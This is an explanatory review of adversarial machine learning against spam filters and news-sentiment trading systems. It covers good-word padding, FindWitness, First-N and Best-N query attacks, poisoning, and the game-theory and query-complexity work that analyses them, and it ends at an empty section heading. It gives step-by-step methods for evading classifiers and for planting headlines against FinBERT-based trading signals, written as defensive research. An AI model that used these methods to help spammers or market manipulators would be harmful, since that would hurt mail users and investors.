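# How attackers probe and manipulate spam filters and news-sentiment trading signals

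## How filters and trading systems turn text into decisions

A spam filter separates unwanted bulk email (spam) from legitimate email (ham). Many filters learn from old messages that people have marked as spam or ham, estimating how strongly each word indicates one or the other. News-driven trading systems similarly estimate whether each financial headline is good or bad for a company, then buy or sell its shares accordingly.

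Spam filters and trading systems both act on text written by strangers, often before any person has seen it. Anyone who gains from a wrong decision has a reason to shape the text. Researchers describe three methods. Probing, or querying, means sending test inputs to a classifier and learning from its decisions. An evasion attack changes an input so that a fixed, already trained classifier misjudges it. A poisoning attack corrupts the examples or user reports that the classifier learns from.

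### A filter as a sum of word weights

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham described a filter he built from about 4,000 spam messages and as many ham messages. His program split every message, headers included, into words and word-like fragments and counted how often each occurred in spam and in ham. He would not have thought of some of the resulting signs of spam himself. For example, "ff0000", the code for bright red text in a web page, turned out to be as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term.

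The arithmetic behind such filters is Bayes' rule with one simplifying assumption, that words occur independently of each other once it is settled whether the message is spam or ham. The assumption is false of real language (hence "naive" Bayes), but it makes the calculation easy. The odds that a message is spam become a product:

odds of spam = P(spam)/P(ham) × P(word 1 | spam)/P(word 1 | ham) × P(word 2 | spam)/P(word 2 | ham) × …

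Here P(word 1 | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain word 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log [P(spam)/P(ham)] + the sum, over the words, of log [P(word | spam)/P(word | ham)]

Each term in the sum is the weight of one word. A word that occurs in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 legitimate ones has a ratio of 20 and a weight of ln 20, or about +3.0. If the counts are reversed, the weight is about −3.0. The first term is the same for every message, so it can be moved into the threshold. Lowd and Meek point out in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* that this leaves a list of weights and a threshold, with negative weights for words that are more common in legitimate email.

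Graham's version doubles the ham counts to protect legitimate mail and keeps every word's spam probability between 0.01 and 0.99. A probability p converts to a weight of ln [p/(1 − p)], so these limits keep every weight between −4.6 and 4.6. The filter starts from even odds and uses only the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. Graham's essay lists word probabilities for several messages, which is enough to score a short message such as "Madam, very sorry to write, but this investment is valuable" by hand, if unlisted words are treated as neutral.

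| Word | Spam probability in Graham's mail | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| madam | 0.99 | +4.60 |
| investment | 0.86 | +1.79 |
| valuable | 0.82 | +1.54 |
| very | 0.15 | −1.75 |
| sorry | 0.08 | −2.41 |

The weights add up to about 3.8, which corresponds to a spam probability of 0.98. Graham treated a message as spam above 0.9, or 2.2 on the logarithmic scale, so the filter blocks this one. Adding the word "shortest", which had a spam probability of 0.047 in Graham's mail and so a weight of −3.0, lowers the total to about 0.8 and the probability to 0.68, and the filter delivers the message. Researchers use the term "good word" for a word like this, which a filter counts as evidence that a message is legitimate.

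Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, call the distance between a message's score and the threshold its gap. The example starts with a gap of 1.6. One of the real spam messages in Graham's essay has fifteen weights that sum to 2.23, a gap of 0.03, and his filter caught it with a spam probability of 0.9027. Gaps matter because the filter compares only the total weight with the threshold, so a spammer who cannot drop the incriminating words can try to outweigh them with innocent ones.

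Maximum entropy filters (called logistic regression in most textbooks) and linear support vector machines also add up weights and compare the total with a threshold. They choose the weights jointly to separate the marked examples as well as possible, whereas naive Bayes calculates each weight separately from its own counts. A learned classifier may be only one of several components in a working filter, as Nelson, Barreno and colleagues note of SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*.

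### The threshold and the two kinds of error

A filter can fail by blocking ham (a false positive) or by letting spam through (a false negative). Lowering the threshold blocks more spam but also more ham.

Graham judged that for most users, losing a legitimate message is an order of magnitude worse than receiving a spam. He added that good filters make the problem worse because people stop checking the spam folder. His *Better Bayesian Filtering* cites a filter that Pantel and Lin presented in 1998, which caught 92% of spam but blocked 1.16% of legitimate mail. Someone who gets a hundred legitimate messages a day would lose more than one of them daily. Graham thought these figures explained why so few people had adopted the method. His own filter missed fewer than 5 spams in 1,000 with no false positives, but he tested it only on his own mail, which is a small and rather unusual sample.

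Some filters add a middle category between spam and legitimate mail. SpamBayes, the open-source filter that Nelson and colleagues studied, has two thresholds and marks messages that score between them as "unsure". This helps only while the category stays small. If the filter marks every message as unsure, the user has to read them all.

Setting a filter to block less legitimate mail also makes it easier to evade. Lowd and Meek ran most of their experiments on Hotmail messages with thresholds that blocked 10% of legitimate mail, a very high rate that they attributed partly to users mislabeling messages. When they briefly tried 5%, the filters were easier to defeat with added good words. This is expected, because raising the threshold to spare legitimate mail also reduces how far a blocked spam message's score must fall for it to get through.

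### From headlines to an order

Firms do not publish how their trading systems process news, so most descriptions come from research prototypes. Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026), in *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, built one from earlier published designs, and its steps are a reasonable guide to the general method.

The system collects headlines, either from a paid vendor such as Refinitiv or by copying them from public web pages. It then has to match each headline to a company, but a search for one company also returns stories that mention it only in passing. For example, a Refinitiv query for Microsoft returned a headline about a 13% surge in Nvidia's shares. The article mentioned that Microsoft's shares had fallen by 1%. A system that matched the headline to Microsoft would have recorded very good news for the company on a day when its shares fell.

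Next, a language model gives each headline a sentiment score, which measures how favourable the text is to the company, here from −1 to +1. If three headlines about a company score +0.8, +0.6 and +0.7 in one day, the day's sentiment is their mean, +0.7. In a study by Rizvani and colleagues, FinBERT, a language model adapted to financial text, scored nine Nvidia headlines from 1 August 2024. The system matched eight of them to the company, and their scores ranged from −0.29 to +0.90, with a mean of about +0.45.

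Daily means jump about, so the prototype averages them over seven days. If the six days before were neutral, the 0.7 becomes 0.7/7 = 0.1. The system then combines this with a forecast from past prices:

trading signal = (price weight × forecast price change) + (news weight × average sentiment)

A trading signal is a number that a system uses to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. For example, if the price forecast has a weight of 0.9 and the news score a weight of 0.1, a forecast rise of 1% (0.01) and a news score of 0.1 give a signal of 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019. A system that buys above 0.015 and sells below −0.015 would place a buy order. A fund with $1 million that commits 5% of its capital to each signal would buy $50,000 of the shares when the market next opens.

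The order depends on each headline. If the model had scored the +0.6 headline at −0.9, the daily mean would be 0.2, the seven-day average about 0.03 and the signal about 0.012, too low to trigger a buy order. If the matching step had missed all three headlines, only the price forecast of 0.009 would remain, and again there would be no order. Averaging reduces the effect of a single day's news to a seventh but keeps that day in the calculation for a week. The practical effect of these changes depends on the weights, which Rizvani and colleagues tuned on past data and which an outsider would not know.

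### A classification of attacks

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) sorts attacks on learning systems along three axes, and much of the later literature adopted this scheme.

Influence describes whether the attacker can affect what the system learns. A causative attack, also called poisoning, alters the training data. An exploratory attack leaves training alone and works through the inputs, so it covers both probing and evasion. The next axis is the type of security violation. Integrity attacks get harmful items accepted, and availability attacks cause so many errors that the system stops being useful, for instance because it blocks legitimate items. The last axis, specificity, ranges from attacks targeted at one particular message to indiscriminate attacks, where any success will do.

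For email, influence and type of violation combine as follows.

| | Spam gets through (integrity) | Ham gets blocked (availability) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker affects training (causative) | The attacker's messages enter the training set as ham, and later spam with the same words passes | Spam full of a competitor's name enters the training set, and the competitor's real email goes to the spam folder |
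| Attacker only sends inputs (exploratory) | The spammer disguises incriminating words or adds innocent ones | The attacker looks for kinds of legitimate message that the filter already misjudges |

Nelson and colleagues give two reasons an attacker might want a filter to block legitimate email. A contractor bidding for work may want competing bids to vanish, which is a targeted attack. Or a spammer may ruin the filter indiscriminately until the victim switches it off, after which all the spam arrives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) expanded the scheme to include privacy violations, in which an attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. It also noted that spammers' known attacks on working filters tended to be exploratory integrity attacks, in the lower left of the table.

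The scheme fits trading systems less well than spam filters. A false story scored as genuine good news resembles spam that gets through, and a real headline that the system fails to match to its company resembles a legitimate email that gets blocked. But a sentiment model can also mistake good news for bad, so the system may sell when it should have bought, and mail filters have no close equivalent of this error. Poisoning is also harder if the system uses a ready-made language model and does not retrain it on the day's headlines.

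### What each attacker can observe

Attackers need feedback to improve by trial and error, and the amount they get varies a great deal. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) distinguish attacks that use the model's gradients (the exact direction each change to the input would move the output), its confidence scores, or only its final decisions. Computing gradients requires knowledge of the model's internals. Final decisions are the least informative, and they are normally all a spammer sees.

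A filter's decisions can still be very useful to an attacker. A spammer can open an account with a mail provider, send it a test message and see which folder the message lands in. The result is only one bit, spam or not spam, but it comes quickly and from the filter under attack, and the spammer can change one word and try again. Barreno and colleagues point out that an attacker who already knows which learning algorithm is in use may need only a few well-chosen probes. Without that knowledge, the number of probes could grow with the size of the space of possible inputs.

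Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, calls an attack active if the spammer gets feedback from the filter and passive if not. He lists feedback channels that need no account: error messages during delivery, non-delivery reports, and web bugs, which are remote images that alert the spammer when the recipient's mail program loads them. These channels can be slow. In his own experiment, he sent 10,000 messages to a single user to find a small set of words that would get a spam through the filter. He argues that cutting off the feedback defeats active attacks "trivially", and for those channels he is probably right. A provider that accepts anyone as a customer has a harder problem, because a spammer can open an account, send test messages to it, and see which ones land in the spam folder.

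A test account is useful to a spammer if the provider runs one filter for everybody, because the account reveals the filter that guards the other customers too. Graham wanted a separate filter for each user partly for this reason. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, worked almost as a password in his mail, and a spammer could not have learned that from their own account. Sending test messages also takes money and effort. Lowd and Meek reckon that 100,000 test messages are reasonable for getting 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts.

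Someone who plants news cannot see the trading system's sentiment scores or signals, and usually cannot see its orders either. In the scenario that Rizvani and colleagues study, the attacker knows little more than that the system uses headlines and trades a particular stock. The attacker can see the market price, but that also moves with company results, interest rates, other news and everyone else's trades.

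A rough calculation shows how little an attacker can learn from a share price. Suppose that a planted headline shifts the price by 0.1% on average, and that the price ordinarily moves by about 2% a day (one standard deviation). Over n independent trials, the uncertainty in the average is 2%/√n. For the effect to be twice that uncertainty, √n must be 40, so the attacker needs about 1,600 planted headlines, whereas a mail filter gives a clear result after one test message. A $50,000 order in a large company's shares would move the price by much less than 0.1%, so its effect would take even more trials to detect. Each trial is also public, and an editor or regulator may notice it. A manipulator can see from the price whether a scheme made money, but can learn very little about which system reacted or to which words.

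The attacker's best substitute for the real system is a surrogate model, a copy or imitation on which to prepare the attack in private. FinBERT is free to download, so anyone can score draft headlines with it as often as they like. Success against the real system depends on whether the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on a model other than the one it was prepared on, and on weights and thresholds that the surrogate does not contain.

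## Added words and test messages, 2002 to 2005

Spammers began adapting to learning filters within months of Graham's first essay. In *The Spammer's Compendium*, Graham-Cumming (2003) described eleven tricks he had found while developing POPFile, a free naive Bayes filter. Some hid words typical of spam from the filter, for instance by putting spaces between the letters or replacing letters with digits. Others added innocent text, often hidden from the recipient, such as white words on a white background.

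Such tricks soon became normal. In *Novelty, Trends and Questions*, Graham-Cumming (2004) found tricks in 80% of the 28 million spam messages that the security company Sophos collected between July 2003 and April 2004. The share without tricks was rising, though, and he thought some spammers had realised that tricks made their messages easier to spot.

### Why misspellings and random words failed

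Graham (2003), in *So Far, So Good*, called attempts to hide incriminating words a complete failure. In his mail, "Viagra" had a spam probability of 0.9848 and "V1agra" 0.9998, which convert to weights of about 4.2 and 8.5. The misspelling doubled the evidence against the message because people who write about Viagra in legitimate email spell it correctly. Graham's own mail was often about spam, so the gap would be smaller for most users. A new misspelling helps only until the filter learns it, so a spammer would have to be among the first to use nearly every misspelling he tried.

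Random text was at least as popular. In *Random Acts of Spamness* (Delio, 2004), a SpamBayes developer said that at least half of the spam he looked at contained a paragraph or two of it, whereas until recently he had seen one or two such messages a week. Spammers may have added it to evade filters that compare a short fingerprint of each message with the fingerprints of known spam, because random text gives every copy a different fingerprint. So its popularity does not prove that it worked against learning filters.

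In August 2003 Graham thought that adding random dictionary words to spam made little difference. Most of them had never occurred in his mail, so his filter treated them as roughly neutral. Within two years, Lowd and Meek averaged the weights of some 23,000 dictionary words in two filters trained on Hotmail messages and found that the average word counted slightly towards spam in both. They argue that this happened because most email was now spam and much of that spam contained random words, so an obscure word was more likely to have come from a spammer's dictionary than from a friend.

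Results still varied from one mailbox to the next. *Weird Spam* (Meyer, 2004) describes a SpamBayes user who complained that a message full of random words had got past the filter with a spam score of 1%. Meyer's own copy of the filter gave the same message a score of 99%.

### Common words instead of random ones

A better guess is to add words that nearly everybody uses. Wittel and Wu tested this in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), using SpamBayes and CRM114, another open-source filter. They trained both filters on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages from public collections, then chose a very short spam message that both caught. For each number of added words, they made 1,000 versions of the message, first with words from a dictionary and then with words from a list of common English words with the spammy ones removed. SpamBayes classified the versions as follows.

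| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / ham | Common words: spam / unsure / ham |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 999 / 1 / 0 | 1,000 / 0 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Graham-Cumming later summarised this as showing that 50 common words were enough to get past SpamBayes, which is true only if a message rated "unsure" counts as getting past. It took 100 words to get most versions accepted as ham. With that many words, SpamBayes accepted 943 versions, and training it on the original short message lowered the number only to 735.

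CRM114 caught every version, and adding common words even tended to raise its spam scores. The filter analyzes sequences of words as well as single words, and Wittel and Wu suspected that the added words had formed sequences it associated with spam.

SpamBayes developers doubted the result, and one of them, Meyer (2004), repeated the test in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*. He also used public mail collections and got a similar result, with SpamBayes accepting 781 of 1,000 versions as ham when they contained 100 added words. He then trained the filter on his own mail and attacked it with the same short message. SpamBayes accepted none of the versions with up to 400 added words as ham, although it marked many as unsure.

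Personal training therefore mattered a great deal, at least for this one user. The missing headers may also have mattered. According to conference notes that Apache (2004) published, Wittel and Wu left out most headers because their spam and ham came from different collections, and the server names would have revealed which messages were spam. The precaution was reasonable, but it removed evidence that a working filter would have had.

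### One word repeated a thousand times

Two years later, POPFile was shown to be vulnerable to a single common word. Most filters check only whether a word occurs in a message, but POPFile applied a word's weight each time it appeared. In *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack*, Guillion and Graham-Cumming (2006) took a real pharmacy spam that POPFile had given a spam probability of 0.999829 and added the word "one" 1,000 times. The word leaned only slightly toward ham, with a probability of 0.536 for ham and 0.464 for spam, but POPFile then classified the message as ham with near certainty.

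From the published probabilities, each "one" has a weight of ln(0.464/0.536), or about −0.143. The original message had log odds of about +8.7, so 61 repetitions would have brought it to even odds, and 1,000 lowered its log odds to about −134.

Guillion and Graham-Cumming also looked at the word lists of several long-time POPFile users. Between 50% and 80% of the 100 most common English words (after removing those POPFile ignored) leaned towards ham, so they estimated that a randomly chosen common word would work 50% to 80% of the time. They did not test this estimate by sending messages. The weakness was easy to fix by limiting how often a word counts in one message or ignoring words with probabilities near 0.5.

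### Learning from test messages

All these attacks are passive. At a conference at MIT in January 2004, Graham-Cumming presented a passive and an active attack on POPFile. His passive attack added random words to a short spam message, and POPFile let through only 0.04% of the resulting messages.

In the active attack, Graham-Cumming sent 10,000 messages to a single user, each containing random words and a web bug to show whether it had got through. He trained a second Bayesian filter on the words in the messages that got through, and it gradually learned which words the first filter associated with legitimate mail. Atwood, in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, described the attack as an "evil" POPFile defeating a good one.

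Lowd and Meek point out that a blocked message reveals little about the random words in it, so the attacker learns mainly from the rare messages that get through. If the active test had the same success rate as the passive one, about four of 10,000 messages would have gotten through. Web bugs are also an imperfect signal, because they show only that something opened the message, and they don't work if the mail program blocks remote images.

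The web was an easier source of good words for attacking a single victim. A commenter suggested that spammers could collect words from the pages where they had found a person's address. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, had already tried this with his own address, and about 40% of the uncommon words near it occurred only in his legitimate mail. He found the method practical, though less effective than sending test messages. His result also weakens the argument that personal filters are safe because spammers cannot know what their victims write about.

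### Good words without feedback: the Hotmail experiments

Lowd and Meek measured passive and active attacks on the same scale. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages from before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages from different users in the first week of May. Hotmail volunteers had labelled these messages, taken from their own mail, as spam or legitimate. Each filter used almost 290,000 words and other features, and the researchers set both thresholds to block 10% of legitimate mail.

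They then rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 therefore moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold, and adding any list of words whose weights total −1 gets half of the blocked spam past the filter. All the attacks can then be compared by the number of words they add.

The passive attacks used word frequencies from news articles published by Reuters in 1987, from written and spoken British English, and from posts on USENET, an early network of discussion groups. One attack used the most frequent words in each collection. The other, called a frequency ratio attack, ranked words by how much more often they occurred in the collection than in a public archive of spam. This resembles the naive Bayes calculation, but with public text in place of private mail. The table gives the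 number of words needed to get half of the blocked spam past the filter.

| Source of words | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, maximum entropy | Frequency ratio, naive Bayes | Frequency ratio, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| USENET | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

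The best passive attacks needed 112 added words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy, but a spammer would not have known which collection to take the words from. Reuters was the best source against naive Bayes and the worst against maximum entropy, and USENET was the reverse. For a spammer who didn't know which filter was in use, the safest choice would have been spoken English or USENET, since neither needed more than 257 words against either filter.

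### FindWitness, First-N and Best-N

Lowd and Meek's active attacks avoid the wasted tests in Graham-Cumming's method by starting from a message that the filter only just blocks. Adding almost any good word then gets the message through, so every test gives useful information.

A procedure called FindWitness produces this message. The attacker needs a spam message that the filter blocks and a legitimate message that it delivers. FindWitness changes the legitimate message one word at a time. It first removes the words that do not occur in the spam message, then adds the missing words from the spam message, and stops when the filter blocks the result.

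The earlier example, "Madam, very sorry to write, but this investment is valuable", scored 3.8 with Graham's weights, against a threshold of 2.2. Suppose the only words with a weight in the attacker's legitimate message are "very", "sorry" and "shortest". The attacker sees only the last column of this table.

| Step | Weighted words in the message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | very, sorry, shortest | −7.16 | delivered |
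| Remove "shortest" | very, sorry | −4.16 | delivered |
| Add "madam" | very, sorry, madam | 0.44 | delivered |
| Add "investment" | very, sorry, madam, investment | 2.23 | blocked |

The last two messages differ by one word and lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The blocked one is only 0.03 above it.

First-N then adds dictionary words to the blocked message, one word per test. If the filter delivers the message, the word goes on the list of good words, and the attack stops when the list has n words. Here "shortest", with a weight of −3.0, would lower the score to −0.77 and qualify. So would two more words with invented weights, "draft" at −1.2 and "minutes" at −0.4. First-N cannot measure the difference between these words, even though "shortest" lowers the score more than seven times as much as "minutes".

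The order of the steps in FindWitness can affect which words First-N finds. If the attacker had added "madam" last, the blocked message would have scored 3.77. Neither "draft" nor "minutes" could have brought that score below 2.2, so First-N would have missed both. Lowd and Meek found such failures rare in practice, and an attacker can start again with a different pair of messages.

Best-N ranks good words by testing them against spammy words. To find the spammy words, the attacker adds dictionary words to a message that the filter only just delivers and notes which ones get it blocked. Suppose "offer" has an invented weight of +2.0. Adding it raises that message's score from 0.44 to 2.44, so the filter blocks the message and the attacker learns that "offer" is spammy. The attacker then adds "offer" to the message that was already blocked, which raises its score to 4.23, and tries each good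 word in turn. With "shortest" the score falls to 1.23 and the filter delivers the message, but with "draft" or "minutes" it stays above 3 and the message is still blocked. The attacker has learned that "shortest" outweighs "offer" and the other two do not.

An attacker who wants only one word can now discard "draft" and "minutes". One who wants two keeps "shortest" and tries other spammy words to find the heavier of the other two. This would fail in this example because the attacker can only detect spammy words with weights above 1.76, and both remaining good words weigh less than that. After ten spammy words in a row without progress, Best-N fills the empty places at random from the remaining candidates.

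Lowd and Meek ran each attack 100 times against each filter, using a dictionary of 23,000 words. The table shows how many added words got half of the blocked spam past each filter, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best passive attack | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First-N | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best-N | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

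Best-N needs many test messages, mainly because it tests the whole dictionary twice, once for good words and once for spammy ones. This takes about 46,000 messages before it starts ranking words. First-N stops as soon as its list is full. In more than 60% of runs, it found 100 good words with fewer than 1,000 test messages.

### When the queries pay for themselves

Since a passive list can also free half of the blocked spam, what the attacker buys with test messages is a shorter list. The saving applies to every message in the mailing, whereas the tests are a single expense. If data is the only cost, the break-even point is:

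size of mailing = (extra test messages × size of a test message) / (words saved × size of a word)

Against a maximum entropy filter, First-N needs 129 fewer added words per message than the best passive list, but it requires 4,262 test messages. If a test message is 2,000 bytes and a word with its space is six, First-N reduces the total data sent after about 11,000 messages, or about 19,000 against naive Bayes. Moving from First-N to Best-N saves many fewer words and requires far more tests, so it reduces the total only after about 650,000 messages against naive Bayes and 2 million against maximum entropy.

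These figures are rough and probably too low, because test messages also require accounts and a way to check the results. If that makes each test message ten times as expensive, the mailing has to be ten times as large. But the formula leaves out the advantages of a short list. The SpamBayes developer whom Delio interviewed said that spammers cannot add too much garbage, or people will not read the sales pitch.

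Against a large provider that used one filter for everybody, First-N would have been practical under almost any assumptions, while Best-N made sense only for very large mailings. A spammer could get by with fewer test messages by testing only words that the passive method already ranks highly, or by testing several words at once. Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* is a theoretical analysis of how many queries it takes to get a single message through with the fewest changes.

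### Why the more accurate filter was easier to beat

When both filters blocked the same share of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But attackers who used test messages needed only a third as many added words to defeat it as to defeat naive Bayes.

The difference comes from the strongest good words. On the rescaled measure, the average good word had about the same weight in both filters, −0.024 in naive Bayes and −0.023 in maximum entropy, but the best single word had a weight of −0.13 in naive Bayes and −0.63 in maximum entropy. Two words of that strength would get more than half of the blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter, while the same result against naive Bayes would take at least eight of its best words.

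Part of the reason is probably how each filter handles words that tend to occur together. Naive Bayes counts "refinance", "lenders" and "mortgage" as three independent pieces of evidence even if they nearly always appear in the same messages. Spam therefore scores far above the threshold, and one good word closes little of the gap. Maximum entropy sets its weights jointly and avoids most of this double counting, which makes it more accurate but also leaves a smaller gap for a good word to close.

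Large weights make a filter vulnerable only if the attacker can find them. In about half of the comparisons, passive attacks needed more words against maximum entropy than against naive Bayes. A clear difference between the two filters appeared when the attacker could send test messages, and an accuracy test on ordinary mail would not have revealed it.

### Random answers, smaller weights and retraining

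A filter could look for lists of unrelated words. Lowd and Meek did not expect this defence to last, because a spammer can search the web for paragraphs rich in the same words, or use a language model to write sentences around them.

Another defense is for the filter to reverse some decisions at random, so that attackers can't rely on the result of a single test message. If the filter reverses 10% of its decisions, an attacker who sends each test five times and goes with the majority result will be wrong less than 1% of the time. The attack still works but takes five times as many messages, and the filter misplaces a tenth of everybody's mail. Adding errors only near the threshold would spare most ordinary messages, but an attacker who got inconsistent results could then infer that a message was close to it.

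Lowd and Meek made the maximum entropy filter somewhat harder to beat by retraining it with a heavier penalty on large weights. The active attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, which would raise First-N from 20 words to between 32 and 40, and Best-N from 9 to between 14 and 18. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes, and they expected that reducing the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

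Retraining worked far better. They split the 10,000 test messages in half and attacked every spam message in one half, adding random words from a list of 1,000 good words until the message got through or they had added 100 words. If 100 words were not enough, they kept the original message. They added this half, correctly labelled, to the training data and retrained the filters. They then attacked the spam in the other half and measured how much less of it the filters blocked than before any attack.

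| Filter | First-N words | Best-N words |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, before retraining | 62.52% less | 87.22% less |
| Maximum entropy, before retraining | 99.76% less | 99.94% less |
| Naive Bayes, after retraining | 0.02% more | 1.38% more |
| Maximum entropy, after retraining | 0.30% more | 0.15% less |

Before retraining, the attack got almost all spam past the maximum entropy filter. After retraining, both filters did about as well as if there had been no attack, and in some cases slightly better, because good words that appear in thousands of spam messages no longer indicate legitimate mail.

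Lowd and Meek called these experiments preliminary, and the scenario favoured the filter in several ways. The 5,000 new messages would have had little influence among 500,000 old ones, so the researchers duplicated the new ones up to 100 times and kept the number of copies that gave the best results on the test data. A provider would have to choose that number before seeing the next attack. The filters also had a large supply of attacked spam at once, all of it correctly labelled. In practice the labels come from users, who have to receive the spam before they can report it.

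The results also measure only how much spam the filter blocked. The 1,000 words were good words because people used them in legitimate mail, so a filter that learns to associate them with spam may block more of that mail. Wittel and Wu had already called for research on this effect of retraining. A spammer could also cause it deliberately, which would be a form of poisoning.

Most importantly, the simulated attacker never adapted. The second half of the spam used the same 1,000 words that the filters had just been retrained to discount, whereas a real spammer could run First-N again on the retrained filter. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can retrain faster than spammers can find new words. Their results make this doubtful for a filter that anyone can test. First-N took about 4,000 test messages against the weaker filter, and the spammer could send many of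 them at once. The provider would have to collect enough newly labelled spam before it could respond. The retrained filter might have been harder to probe, since its most useful good words were gone, but Lowd and Meek did not test this.

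## How many queries an attacker needs: theory since 2004

In their good-word experiments, Lowd and Meek counted the test messages that a few methods of attack needed against two filters. Theorists study whole families of filters, to work out how little an attacker can change a message and still disguise it, and how many queries it takes to find a disguise close to that minimum. An early formal treatment left out queries because it assumed that the attacker already knew everything about the filter.

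### Spam filtering as a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) described spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones, and measuring a feature of a message may also count as a loss. The spammer gains from each delivered spam and loses from each change. In the paper's experiments, the spammer gained 20 for a delivered spam and lost 1 for each added word, so adding up to 20 words was worthwhile. The filter lost 1 for each spam it missed and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked.

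The spammer's best reply to a naive Bayes filter is the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold. If those changes cost more than a delivered spam is worth, the spammer leaves the message alone. When all words cost the same, the spammer can easily find the cheapest set by adding the good words with the largest weights first. When costs differ, the problem is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the weights to multiples of a fixed step and built up a solution one feature at a time, which took about half a second per email in their slowest case.

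The filter can then adjust to this spammer. For each incoming message, it asks which original spam messages the spammer would have turned into it:

P(message | spam, after disguise) = the sum of P(original | spam) over all originals that the spammer would change into this message, or send unchanged

The example message "Madam, very sorry to write, but this investment is valuable" scored 3.8 against a threshold of 2.2 and got through once the spammer added "shortest". If "shortest" is the best good word available, the adjusted filter calculates that it would have blocked the message without that word, so it adds the probability of the unpadded spam to that of the padded spam. It then compares the total with the probability that a legitimate sender wrote the padded version.

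Dalvi and colleagues tested this on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table gives the number of spam messages missed when the filter's penalty for blocking a legitimate message was 10.

| What the spammer does | Ordinary filter | Adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | |
| Adds words at a fixed price per word | 481 | 93 |
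| Adds words at a price per letter | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

When the spammer could add words for a fixed penalty, the ordinary filter missed every spam message, and the adjusted filter restored almost all of the lost detection. The adjusted filter also blocked slightly less legitimate mail (no messages instead of two when the spammer added words). A spammer who can easily disguise a message will not send it undisguised, so an undisguised message that looks like spam is more likely to be legitimate.

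These results depend on the spammer making exactly the changes the filter was designed to detect. If the spammer adds another word with the same weight as "shortest", the example's score falls to about −2.2. Removing any single word then leaves the score below the threshold, so the adjusted filter does not recognise the message as altered spam and delivers it. The experiments included only spammers who changed their messages as little as possible, and they would not have added the extra word.

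When Dalvi and colleagues repeated the game, the filter's average result alternated between two values. Once spam was full of the best good words, the retrained filter stopped counting them as good, and the spammer switched to others. The old words then disappeared from spam and became good words again. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a stable pair of strategies exists for a simplified game in which each change either carries a penalty of one unit or is impossible, but finding it requires knowing the exact probability of every message.

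### Replacing knowledge with queries

Lowd and Meek considered it unrealistic to assume that the spammer knows every weight in the filter. *Adversarial Learning* defined adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), a problem in which the attacker has to learn about the filter. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it delivers, and can then submit any message and see the verdict. Each submission is called a membership query.

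Each possible message has an adversarial cost, which measures how far it is from the spam that the attacker would ideally send:

cost = the sum, over the features, of (price of changing the feature × size of the change)

The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost of any message that the filter delivers. A family of filters is ACRE k-learnable if some method can always find a delivered message that costs at most k times this minimum. The number of queries must be polynomial in the number of features and in the length of the descriptions of the filter and the two starting messages, which means it grows no faster than a fixed power of these quantities. With n = 100 features, n² is 10,000, whereas the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰.

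Some filters are not learnable in this sense. If a filter delivers only two messages, one close to the ideal spam and one far from it, an attacker who starts with the distant one can find the other only by guessing. Real filters are more regular, and Lowd and Meek's main results are for linear filters, such as naive Bayes and maximum entropy.

If features can take any value, the attacker can measure the weights almost exactly. FindWitness, the procedure that also starts the First-N and Best-N attacks, finds two messages that differ in one feature and lie on opposite sides of the threshold. The attacker repeatedly halves the difference until a message lies almost exactly on the threshold, then changes that feature by one unit to create a known gap from the threshold. The attacker then changes each of the other features in turn until the verdict flips. If the known gap counts as 1, a feature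 that flips the verdict after a change of 0.25 has a weight of 4, and one that needs a change of 2 has a weight of 0.5.

The disguise that takes the least effort then changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of effort, since the same effort spent on any other feature would change the score less. This method gets as close to the minimum effort as the attacker likes, with a few more queries for each improvement in precision.

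### Words that are either present or absent

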